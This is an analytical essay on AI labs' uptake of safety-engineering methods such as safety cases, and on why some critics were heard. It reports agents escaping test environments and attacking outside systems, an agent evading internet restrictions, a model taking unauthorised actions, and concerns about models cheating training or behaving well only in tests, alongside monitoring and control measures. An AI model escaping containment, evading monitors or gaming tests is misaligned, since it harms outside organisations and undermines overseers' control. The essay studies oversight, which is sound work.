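The engineer complained of being shut out, but two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), noticed that more and more people were describing AI safety as a kind of safety engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argued against this description because they thought it would define the field too narrowly.

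"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" compares three definitions of AI safety. It favors the simplest, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The second concentrates on catastrophes caused by future systems. The third makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs only if it applies the engineers' distinctive methods to AI.

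They argued that the engineering definition would exclude much that people now count as AI safety, including philosophical work on what it means for an AI system to share human values, arguments that almost any capable agent will seek more resources whatever its goals, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them. This work may reduce harm even though it isn't engineering. They added that the choice of definition matters in practice because it influences whose research gets priority and which experts advise governments.

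This is a good argument against the strict definition, but few of the engineers in this dispute need it. Khlaaf can demand a hazard analysis before a hospital uses a chatbot without claiming that philosophers of alignment are in the wrong field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some writers only want to apply lessons from safety engineering to AI. To illustrate the stricter view, they quote Laura Weidinger's team at Google DeepMind, which proposed an approach inspired by system safety that would cover the concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety researchers. But in that passage the team says only that the approach could help coordinate the two communities, which is a much weaker claim than saying that work outside engineering doesn't belong.

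The trend that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe is partly the critics' own work. The 13 publications they cite as connecting AI safety with safety engineering include Dobbe's chapter on system safety, the auditing framework that Raji co-wrote, both of Rismani's studies and the Codex paper. Weidinger's paper and the Codex paper show that some lab staff took part. But a list of people who recommend safety engineering doesn't show how many labs practise it. The product manager who told Rismani and colleagues that companies would have to hire a new kind of person was talking about practice.

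## Did accidents persuade the labs where arguments had not?

By mid-2026 safety engineers' methods had reached research papers and policy documents, but had reached few of the people who run training and tests at the labs. That summer several labs' models broke into other organisations' computers, and the labs changed how they train and test. Some of the changes resemble what the engineers had asked for.

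In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents left the test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The New York Times investigation *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have disclosed similar escapes.

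According to the same investigation, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the accident to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, say the company added no new precautions. Five weeks after the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools, and extended it. The employees weren't safety engineers, but their warning was specific and correct, and it still took an accident to get the change made.

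### What OpenAI tightened

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running in any research job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and it checked each job before letting it resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

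OpenAI's 2022 hazard table for Codex required the company to stop at some combinations of severity and probability. In 2026 OpenAI stopped because of an accident and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. It wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before starting the largest run, but didn't say how much would be enough. It started the run ten days later, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

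OpenAI also redesigned its research systems so that a single break-in wouldn't give a model access to the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back permissions that stayed on when nobody needed them. These are ordinary security precautions, which suggests that Heidy Khlaaf was right about some basic practices being missing. Her claim that very basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the attack is harder to defend. In September another agent got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But OpenAI had only begun to introduce the new controls in August, so this doesn't show that the finished version would have failed.

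After the September escape OpenAI paused training again, and by November it had a stricter rule. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the responsible approach was to train its most advanced models with no live internet access. The August measures had strengthened the safeguards against a hazard, while the November rule was meant to remove it. Engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard, although in OpenAI's case the removal itself depends on software working.

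OpenAI has also published some response times. In August it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore carry on for an hour after a monitor first detected the activity. By November, according to an article on OpenAI's three-stage safeguards from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a job would stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, and OpenAI could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of the command.

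Those 35 seconds cover only the last step. A safety case that relied on stopping the model would also need to include how long the monitors take to detect a problem and how often they miss one. In August OpenAI estimated that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the models they watch, but it gave no miss rate.

OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack its own research systems and try to reach the internet. This is red teaming in the original sense, which Khlaaf accused AI developers of abandoning. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That brings back the risk of common mode failure if those models share blind spots.

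Anthropic responded similarly. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had removed the general promise to pause from its policy six months earlier, so it no longer had a rule requiring it to pause this training.

### A safety case before training continues

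On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which comes closest to the engineers' vocabulary. OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that a safety case for an AI model could be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

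In *OpenAI Releases Safety Guidelines for AI Training*, a summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing (2026) lists three things that the developer must argue.

The first is that training isn't teaching the model to misbehave. Staff and AI agents look for exercises in which a model can score well by cheating, and repair them. According to Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks progress. This responds to the worry that models may behave well only in tests.

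The second is that the model can't get out. Developers have to secure both the sealed environments where models run and the systems that host them, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. The third is that monitors will catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run has to pause automatically, which removes one of the delays in the August arrangement.

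OpenAI's rules for reviewing the argument are more interesting to a safety engineer than the technical list, because several of them match earlier proposals:

| OpenAI's guideline | Earlier demand it resembles | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Another employee writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes and judges the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it | Clymer and colleagues' risk case, in which independent experts argue that a system is dangerous | The dissenter works for the company, whereas Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to pay for the opposing side |
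| A research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any of them can stop the run | The Codex table, which sent middling risks to senior managers | One objection is enough, but OpenAI doesn't tie the veto to a grade of risk |
| A newly found flaw that could invalidate the case sets off a plan to pause every affected run | Feakins and colleagues' demand that a safety case stay in use as a system changes | The company decides whether the flaw matters |
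| Leaders answer for the safety case and for incidents in their performance reviews | The participants in Rismani and colleagues' interviews who said companies would have to change what they reward | The leaders' other goals may still depend on finishing the run |

The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. How well it works will depend on what happens to a dissenter whose report delays an important run. The reviewers all work for the company too. OpenAI wants internal oversight bodies to see the safety case and auditors to have enough access to check it, but it gives neither group the veto that its executives have.

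OpenAI's wording makes it hard to tell where it got the method. The passage mentions "other safety-critical industries", including aviation and nuclear power, but doesn't name a standard or an engineer. The idea may have come through alignment researchers. Tomek Korbak, who worked at OpenAI until the autumn, co-wrote the AI Security Institute's 2025 paper on safety cases. Nothing shows that he worked on the September guidelines, though, and by then anyone interested in AI safety could have read about safety cases.

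OpenAI describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", which omits the engineers' requirement that the argument show the system is acceptably safe. If a company wrote a thorough argument about a large risk and went ahead anyway, the document might count as a safety case under OpenAI's definition, but it would be closer to a risk report under the engineers'.

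### Is training early enough?

The York researchers complained that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model. OpenAI's guidelines address part of that complaint because they apply while developers can still change the model. The idea wasn't new. Buhl and colleagues had already wanted developers to sketch the safety argument during design. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, defined a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in a particular "training or deployment context".

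At first, in its September guidelines, OpenAI covered reinforcement learning but not use by its own staff or release to customers. The guidelines also applied too late to affect some decisions. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers have already chosen most of the text a model learns from. They can use a safety case for reinforcement learning to explain how they dealt with dangerous knowledge in the model, but not to change the earlier decision to include it.

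In November OpenAI described three stages (research, use by employees and release) and said a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's own good behaviour as it widens access. This is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, provided each review starts from the previous one. For example, if the argument for release assumes that training didn't reward deception, the reviewers need to know what happened in training.

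Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety and isn't a safety engineer, thought the September guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice if it followed them fully, but he didn't think they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Engineers similarly study near misses, such as a car that stalls on the rails and clears them just in time, because the next driver may be slower.

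### Evaluators and auditors from outside

Assurance also requires outside scrutiny. In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that Anthropic then agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", with office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic excluded some information that it thought was too likely to leak, such as the design of its models.

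OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. These organisations evaluate AI models or analyse how they work inside, rather than certifying aircraft or reactors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people for four months to check four claims: that training didn't give models a reason to work secretly against the company; that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour; that models haven't tried it while OpenAI staff were using them; and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

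This is almost the outline of a safety case, and an assessor could check its weak point, which is that the third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors can't detect a model's reasons for working against the company, a clean record of internal use may only mean that nobody noticed a problem. Writing the claims out helps readers see this connection, which they could miss if OpenAI reported four separate test results.

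The other agreements are narrower. METR had proposed a broad survey, but it will look for misbehaviour only in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, much as Ryan Greenblatt had wanted for risk reports.

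Mowshowitz's main objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. He also thinks their access falls well short of what Altman pledged, since they can't read the company's internal messages and can speak only to some of its staff.

The labs have also promised auditors, whose job is to check whether a company keeps its promises. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, so the companies can't be sued for breaking it. OpenAI presented its four agreements as part of keeping its side of the accord. But an assessor can examine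 a model for deception very well and never check whether managers paused a run when their rules told them to.

The scrutiny also depends on employees being willing to talk. In the autumn OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied punishing them for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The researchers dispute its account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Another employee, David Robinson, resigned over what he considered the company's weak risk culture, as Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports. An outsider can't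 tell from these statements whose account of the firings is right. Either way, staff who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside group may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

### What else could explain the changes?

OpenAI said it took its August measures because of the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability. The hacking ability alone might have been enough for some of the measures, because in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* the company had already promised safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level.

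The two causes can be partly separated. OpenAI restricted its research jobs immediately after the attack, before it decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities. It also required monitoring whenever any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier and weaker model, used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Astra's level can't explain a rule that also covers weaker models. Astra's level added a requirement to monitor every use of that model with tools. On this evidence, the attack caused the broad tightening, and the capability threshold made it stricter for one model.

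The company's own research also changed its behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods, because the model took unauthorised actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed. The pause did not follow an attack on anyone outside the company. OpenAI restored limited access after adding safeguards. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so it should deploy models gradually and learn from what goes wrong. A safety engineer would agree about the tests, but might object that learning from what goes wrong is a poor plan for systems that can hurt people outside the company.

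According to Mowshowitz, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor in internal tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. The company could therefore act on test results alone, although its managers may have taken bad results more seriously in September, after two escapes, than they would have in June.

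Law is a weaker explanation for the training rules. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with new laws in mind, on 28 May, before the attack. But the framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used internally, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI would want a safety case in the middle of training.

Fear of future regulation and lawsuits is harder to rule out. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four Californian bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. He wrote that the company had not supported some of them before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities; he didn't give the attack as the reason. In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development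 until a third party had approved its safeguards. That came too late to have prompted the August changes, but a company expecting more cases like it has reason to want evidence that it was careful.

### After Piper Alpha

Offshore oil is the clearest comparison among the industries that adopted safety cases after an accident. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990) that operators submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. Britain put this into law in 1992. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for encouraging oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

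In both cases, the accident gave people with power a reason to use a method that others had already developed. OpenAI published its guidelines 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the offshore rules took about four years.

OpenAI could move faster than the offshore industry partly because it had to persuade only itself. After Piper Alpha, Cullen could take evidence in public from the operator and the government, and offshore companies then had to satisfy a regulator whether or not they agreed with safety cases. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. If OpenAI finds its safety cases too slow or expensive, it can rewrite the guidelines, as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause.

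The scale of the harm also differs. The 2026 attacks were break-ins, and it is harder for a government to rely on voluntary promises after 167 deaths. Campos had predicted in 2023 that safety rules rarely change fundamentally without accidents. The events of 2026 support him on company practice, but the American government's main response by the end of September was an unenforceable accord.

Lehane wrote that the labs "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and called for publicly accountable standards instead. Khlaaf and Myers West had made much the same complaint a year earlier. But Lehane wants regulation based on capabilities, so OpenAI would keep the approach that the engineers criticise while handing over some of the authority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

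On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing, which puts the burden of proof on them, as Campos wanted. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company would judge when a model has reached a limit partly by measuring how well it predicts text. OpenAI left open where the first limit should be and what evidence would be enough to pass it.

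## Why were some critics heard and others ignored?

The break-ins of 2026 pushed OpenAI into changes that engineers and some of its own employees had wanted, but they don't explain why, in the years before, some critics got long replies, some saw their methods enter policy documents and others got neither. The critics who knew most about preventing accidents were often not the ones who were received best.

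### How to tell who knows enough

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or skill to judge well. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, the chemist with two Nobel Prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassing is harder to notice when a question needs evidence or skills from more than one field, which Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. He argues that an expert who answers one alone should become less confident, unless they have good reason to think that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He thinks people rarely have such a reason. He objects to experts holding confident opinions about another field, not to their investigating it. Someone who can't master both fields can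 ask a colleague from the other one to check the answer.

The person deciding whom to believe, such as a minister or a member of a lab's board, may have no relevant expertise. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence such a person can use when two experts disagree: how well each one argues, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them (including those who award degrees and licences), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Goldman judges how well experts argue by how they handle objections, rather than by how good they sound. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some sign of knowledge even to a listener who can't follow the details. He is wary of relying on how many experts agree, because a guru's followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion if they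 would have agreed with anything the guru said.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, asked what an outsider can know about a field without working in it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, they distinguish contributory expertise from interactional expertise. A 2008 American Scientist review of their later book describes contributory expertise as enough skill and unwritten know-how to take full part in an activity, such as running experiments in a specialised science. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss the work fluently with the people who do it but can't do it themselves. Reading alone isn't enough to gain interactional expertise. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the book, a person who knows a field only through its technical literature may not know which parts of that literature matter to people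 in the field.

Judging whether a lab's model is acceptably safe takes expertise in both machine learning and risk assessment, so a safety engineer or machine learning researcher who does it alone is working partly outside their own field. Bloomfield and Rushby openly describe themselves in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* as outsiders who use AI but neither study nor build it.

### Six critics compared

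The six cases below include individuals, research groups and a government institute. The tables compare who the critics were, what they offered and what happened, but leave out what they argued.

| Critic | Safety engineering | Machine learning | Access to labs | Worried about catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidy Khlaaf | Audited nuclear plants | Assessed OpenAI's Codex | Worked at OpenAI | Calls the labs' scenarios speculative |
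| Siméon Campos | Months of study, plus standards committees | Tried applying AI standards to language models | An Anthropic co-founder commented on his draft | Yes |
| Clymer, Buhl and AISI | Little of their own, though Bloomfield advised on a template | Research on AI safety and governance | Contacts among lab staff | Yes |
| York group | Academic specialists | Guidance on assuring learned systems | None apparent | Treat it as a hazard to manage |
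| Rismani's team | Under ten years each | Several worked at Google Research | Google staff | Studied social harms instead |
| Forum engineer | Career in safety cases and accident investigation | Works on autonomous machines | Talks with some AI organisations | Yes |

| Critic | Ready-made template | State backing | Venue and tone | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidy Khlaaf | Hazard grades and headings | None | Papers, reports and interviews; accusing | OpenAI used her grades on one product; labs seem not to have replied publicly since |
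| Siméon Campos | Steps from ISO 31000 | None | Forum post; sharp, with proposals | Score of 42, a long debate, no probability limit at any lab |
| Clymer, Buhl and AISI | Four types of argument, several worked sketches | AISI is part of the UK government | Papers; constructive | References in two labs' frameworks and two international reports |
| York group | One short example | None apparent | Academic papers; critical | No sign that a lab has used the 2026 critique |
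| Rismani's team | FMEA and STPA, unadapted | None | Academic papers; exploratory | Two places on a list of 13 publications, no product team known to have adopted the methods |
| Forum engineer | None | None | Forum post; conciliatory | Score of 4, no comments |

Being heard can mean that people answer or that they do what the critic asks, and few of the six critics got both. Campos got answers from people who had helped write or promote the policies he attacked, but no lab adopted the limit he wanted. Clymer, Buhl and AISI saw labs and governments adopt safety cases in some form. Goldman's warning against judging a view by how many people hold it applies to that success. The two international reports share a first author, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than two independent reports would be.

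Khlaaf found an audience, mostly outside the labs. In March 2023 Khlaaf (2023) announced her risk assessment paper on Twitter by accusing the machine learning community of "rampant co-opting and misuse" of engineers' terms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics, urged people to read it and contrasted it with "AI safety", which she called the opposite of actual safety. Alignment researchers who found the paper through this recommendation would have learned from the first line that it was against them. Khlaaf's 2021 templates for autonomous vehicles reached alignment researchers more quietly, through the AISI template on cyberattacks.

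Khlaaf was in effect accusing the labs of epistemic trespassing, although she didn't use the word. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne, the blogger Noahpinion asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The labs could ask Khlaaf the same question, since engineers have no more right than anyone else to decide what "safety" means in ordinary speech, and she could ask it of the labs when they decide which tests count as safety tests.

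The response to the York group's critique is the hardest to judge because the critique only came out in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training but did not name any engineer as its source. McDermid contributed to an international report, which suggests the group already had some standing with policymakers.

Rismani's team has the opposite problem. It has some access to a large company, but there is little sign that its work has changed the company's products. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's list of 13 publications includes both of the team's studies, but a citation doesn't show that a scholar has used the method.

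### A score of 42 and a score of 4

Campos and the engineer both wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI developers needed to learn from older industries. The post by Campos, who was largely self-taught in safety, has a score of 42. An April 2026 copy of the career engineer's post shows a score of 4, with no reactions or comments.

The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the community listens to its own amateurs and ignores outside professionals. Campos's post drew one comment on the forum itself, which Hubinger had also posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. Most of the debate took place on LessWrong, where the engineer's post doesn't seem to have appeared. The engineer's post was also at most four months old when someone saved the copy, while Campos's had years to collect votes. The forum gives some members' votes more weight than others', so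 a score of 4 could come from one or two people. It is very weak evidence of what readers thought of the post, or how many there were.

Campos's post also gave readers more reason to reply. He quoted a particular company's policy and explained his objections to it on a forum that one of the policy's drafters read, and Hubinger commented 77 minutes later. The engineer criticised "certain AI organisations" without naming them, so no one had a particular policy to defend. Campos also published a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where he feared the labs would promote their policies as a basis for regulation. No similar event was approaching when the engineer wrote.

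Campos listed specific changes, down to the wording of a disclaimer. The engineer asked in general terms for safety cases and rules on staff competence, and ended by asking why safety engineers weren't involved. This kind of criticism is harder to dispute than a list of specific changes, but it is also easier to ignore.

Politeness doesn't explain the difference, and the engineer's being new to the community probably mattered more. Campos, posting as simeon_c, called the labs' policies "a pretty toxic meme" and worried that his mix of harsh and constructive passages might not have worked. The engineer asked readers to bear with an unusual perspective, praised the community and apologised in advance for breaking its conventions, which shows how new the engineer was there.

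Campos already knew whom he was arguing with and what they cared about. He thanked several people for comments on his draft, including the forecaster Eli Lifland and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, noting that they didn't necessarily endorse the post. Commenting as simeon_c, he reminded Holden Karnofsky that they had already discussed one of his proposals. He still lacked inside information about the labs' procedures, which he asked for so that a panel could estimate the risks properly.

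In Collins and Evans's terms, Campos was fluent in alignment researchers' language and had learned some of the language of safety engineers. The engineer had practised safety engineering and could explain some of it in alignment researchers' terms. Forum readers can recognise fluency in their own subject much more easily than skill in someone else's.

To explain this, Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that people use signs like Goldman's only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. A reader who trusted Lifland or Clark had a reason to listen to Campos. The engineer had no such introduction, and the qualifications in the post would have meant little to someone who had never worked with a safety engineer.

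### Does standing explain it?

If a critic's standing decides the response, the same criticism should be received better when it comes from someone with higher standing. Engineering credentials clearly weren't the kind of standing that counted, since those of the York group, Khlaaf and the forum engineer were the strongest in the table, and these critics got few public answers from the labs.

Critics' standing among AI researchers is a better explanation, and it fits both the replies to Campos and Khlaaf's career. Four OpenAI colleagues co-wrote the Codex paper with her. After she left OpenAI, she kept much the same grading scheme, and the labs seem not to have answered her publicly. Her qualifications hadn't changed, but her position and tone had, and she was now asking for much more than an assessment of one product. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of standing.

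A clearer sign of its limits comes from inside OpenAI. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, quotes a 2021 tweet by Joshua Achiam, whom it identifies as OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Achiam called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. He counted himself among those worried about human extinction and accepted that most of them would reject his view. The post, which was partly a reply to him, appeared more than four years after the tweet.

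Unlike the forum engineer, Achiam had a job at a leading lab, membership of the community and a reputation that made people remember a tweet. He eventually got an answer, but his standing didn't persuade the field, and in the same year that the answer appeared, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that the company hadn't monitored properly. Standing seems to help a critic get a reply, but there is much less evidence that it gets the critic's demands adopted.

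### Or the cost of saying yes?

Another possible explanation is that labs adopt changes that are easy for them and decline those that are difficult, whoever asks. This explanation can be tested better because most critics asked for several things at once, so we can compare how labs responded to different requests from the same person.

OpenAI's framework now cites risk management standards of the kind Campos recommended, but no lab has adopted his probability limit, which could have forced a lab to stop. OpenAI also took up the safety cases that Clymer and colleagues had promoted, but it assigned another employee, not outside experts, to argue against them. This is cheaper for the company and leaves it in control.

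The resources a method required also mattered inside companies. The obstacles Rismani's interviewees described had nothing to do with who recommended the methods.

Some demands failed even though they were easy to meet. Campos suggested renaming the labs' policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", which would have taken little work, but Anthropic still calls its policy a responsible scaling policy. The new name would plausibly have hurt the company's reputation, because lawmakers could have taken it as a sign not to rely on the document. But anyone can find a hidden drawback in a demand that a lab turned down and a hidden benefit in one it accepted, which makes it hard to test the idea that labs accept the demands that burden them least. A fair test would require asking lab staff to rate the burden of each demand before they saw which ones succeeded.

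The costs of heeding or ignoring a critic also change over time. Stopping a training run is one of the most expensive things a lab can do, and OpenAI did it more than once in 2026. After its agents had attacked another company, continuing as before had become expensive too. OpenAI would therefore have weighed the same demand from a critic very differently in 2023 and in September 2026.

Cost doesn't explain the forum engineer's case either. Inviting a few safety engineers to a discussion costs almost nothing, and nobody on the forum took up the question. But the engineer wasn't asking a particular lab, and most forum readers had no meeting to invite anyone to. Cost can explain which demands a lab refuses, but only if the lab has seen them.

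### Or the better argument?

At least in the short run, good arguments have often failed to persuade. Flawed arguments have often persisted, and real errors have often gone uncorrected after critics found them.

Campos's comparison of reactor limits with the risk of extinction was flawed, but his post still drew a long debate. Hubinger reasonably left the reactor figures out of his reply because he thought the real disagreement was about future laws, so the quality of the comparison had little to do with the attention the post received.

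The best evidence that the quality of criticism doesn't explain who was heard comes from outside the six cases. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring were right and had access that outside critics lack, but by their account they changed nothing before the attack.

Researchers may still accept the better arguments over a longer period. A team at Google DeepMind came close to the critics' view that a model alone is neither safe nor unsafe. Nobody can say how much the critics influenced the team, since anyone who watches people use a chatbot might reach the same conclusion. A fair test would have safety engineers and machine learning researchers separately grade the six critics' documents with the names removed. If they rated the forum engineer's post highly and Campos's document poorly, or the reverse, the forum scores could be more informative than they are now.

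Of the three factors, critics' standing in the AI community best explains who got a reply, and the cost of their demands best explains which ones labs adopted. The quality of the criticism explains the least, though nobody has measured it.

### What six cases can't show

The one clear success, the spread of safety cases, had almost every advantage. Clymer, Buhl and AISI shared the labs' worry about catastrophe, wrote constructively and offered templates that a lab could fill in, and AISI is a government institute. Any one of these advantages could have been enough, or all of them could have been necessary. If each of the seven features in the tables is treated as a yes or no, there are 128 possible combinations. Six cases can cover at most six of those, so many explanations will fit them.

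The features also depend on one another. British regulators already knew safety cases well, so a British government institute was an obvious place to adopt the idea. State backing may have made the method influential, or the method may have got state backing because it was already familiar in Britain.

The cases leave out critics who left no public trace, such as an engineer who gave a talk at a lab and heard polite doubts, or one whom a lab quietly hired and listened to. The forum engineer mentions talks with AI organisations that remained sceptical, and their response may have mattered more than the lack of comments on the post. Choosing famous critics and one obscure one also exaggerates the contrast, because nobody knows how many obscure posts get a score of 4 whatever their subject.

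Finally, forum scores, citations and paragraphs in a lab's policy are different kinds of response, so they can't be compared on one scale. They also take different amounts of time to appear, and Khlaaf's 2023 paper has had years to influence people, compared with months for the York critique.

### Whose judgment of a lab deserves weight?

The response a critic got is a poor guide to the critic's competence. A minister using Goldman's signs of expertise would have trouble with most of them.

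The minister can learn little from how many supporters a criticism has. Forum votes come from people who read the same things, and Levy points out that scientists tend to cite researchers their community takes seriously and ignore those it sees as cranks. He adds that judging whether a field's members agree for good reasons takes expertise in that field. The minister can learn more from agreement between people with different training. Leveson and Greenblatt, for example, separately came to share a worry about how safety cases affect the people who write them.

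Both sides also have interests that could bias them, though their claims may still be right. Lab staff want to release models, and safety engineers and outside testers would gain work from stricter rules.

An engineering licence shows that someone can assess systems whose parts they understand, and a machine learning record shows that someone can build or study models. Neither shows that they can judge how dangerous a frontier model is, and no institution yet qualifies people to do that. Sharing or doubting the labs' fear of catastrophe doesn't qualify them either.

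Past accuracy would be the best guide to whom to take seriously, but there is little record of it. Campos's doubts about the labs' commitments and Karnofsky's expectation that companies would revise their policies quickly have both held up fairly well, but both concern politics. The critics' and labs' claims about danger itself have mostly been too vague to score, and a long run without a disaster is weak evidence when disasters are rare. If labs published estimates for smaller events, such as how many models would escape a test environment in the next year, outsiders would soon learn whose estimates to trust.

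A more useful sign for now is whether a critic has applied a method to an actual AI system. Khlaaf applied one to Codex and had to change the usual order of a risk assessment. Rismani's team applied one to an image generator and reported which details they had to assume. Critics who do this have to find out which parts of their training carry over.

Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target. The experimenters explained to some of them how water bends light, and when the target moved to a different depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it. The explanation still applied because the target was still under water. Similarly, an engineer who has studied how managers override safety staff can probably use that knowledge at an AI lab, which also has managers and safety staff. Failure rates for relays are less likely to help with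 a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Fluency helps too, but it is getting harder for outsiders to acquire. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the most important components of advanced language models now come mostly from companies, whereas universities once did a larger share of the work. An engineer can't pick up unwritten know-how from private conversations inside a company. Collins and Evans also caution in *Expertise revisited II* that merely claiming interactional expertise shouldn't entitle people to intervene in technical decisions. By that standard, speaking well to alignment researchers wasn't enough for Campos, who also had to be right about reactors.

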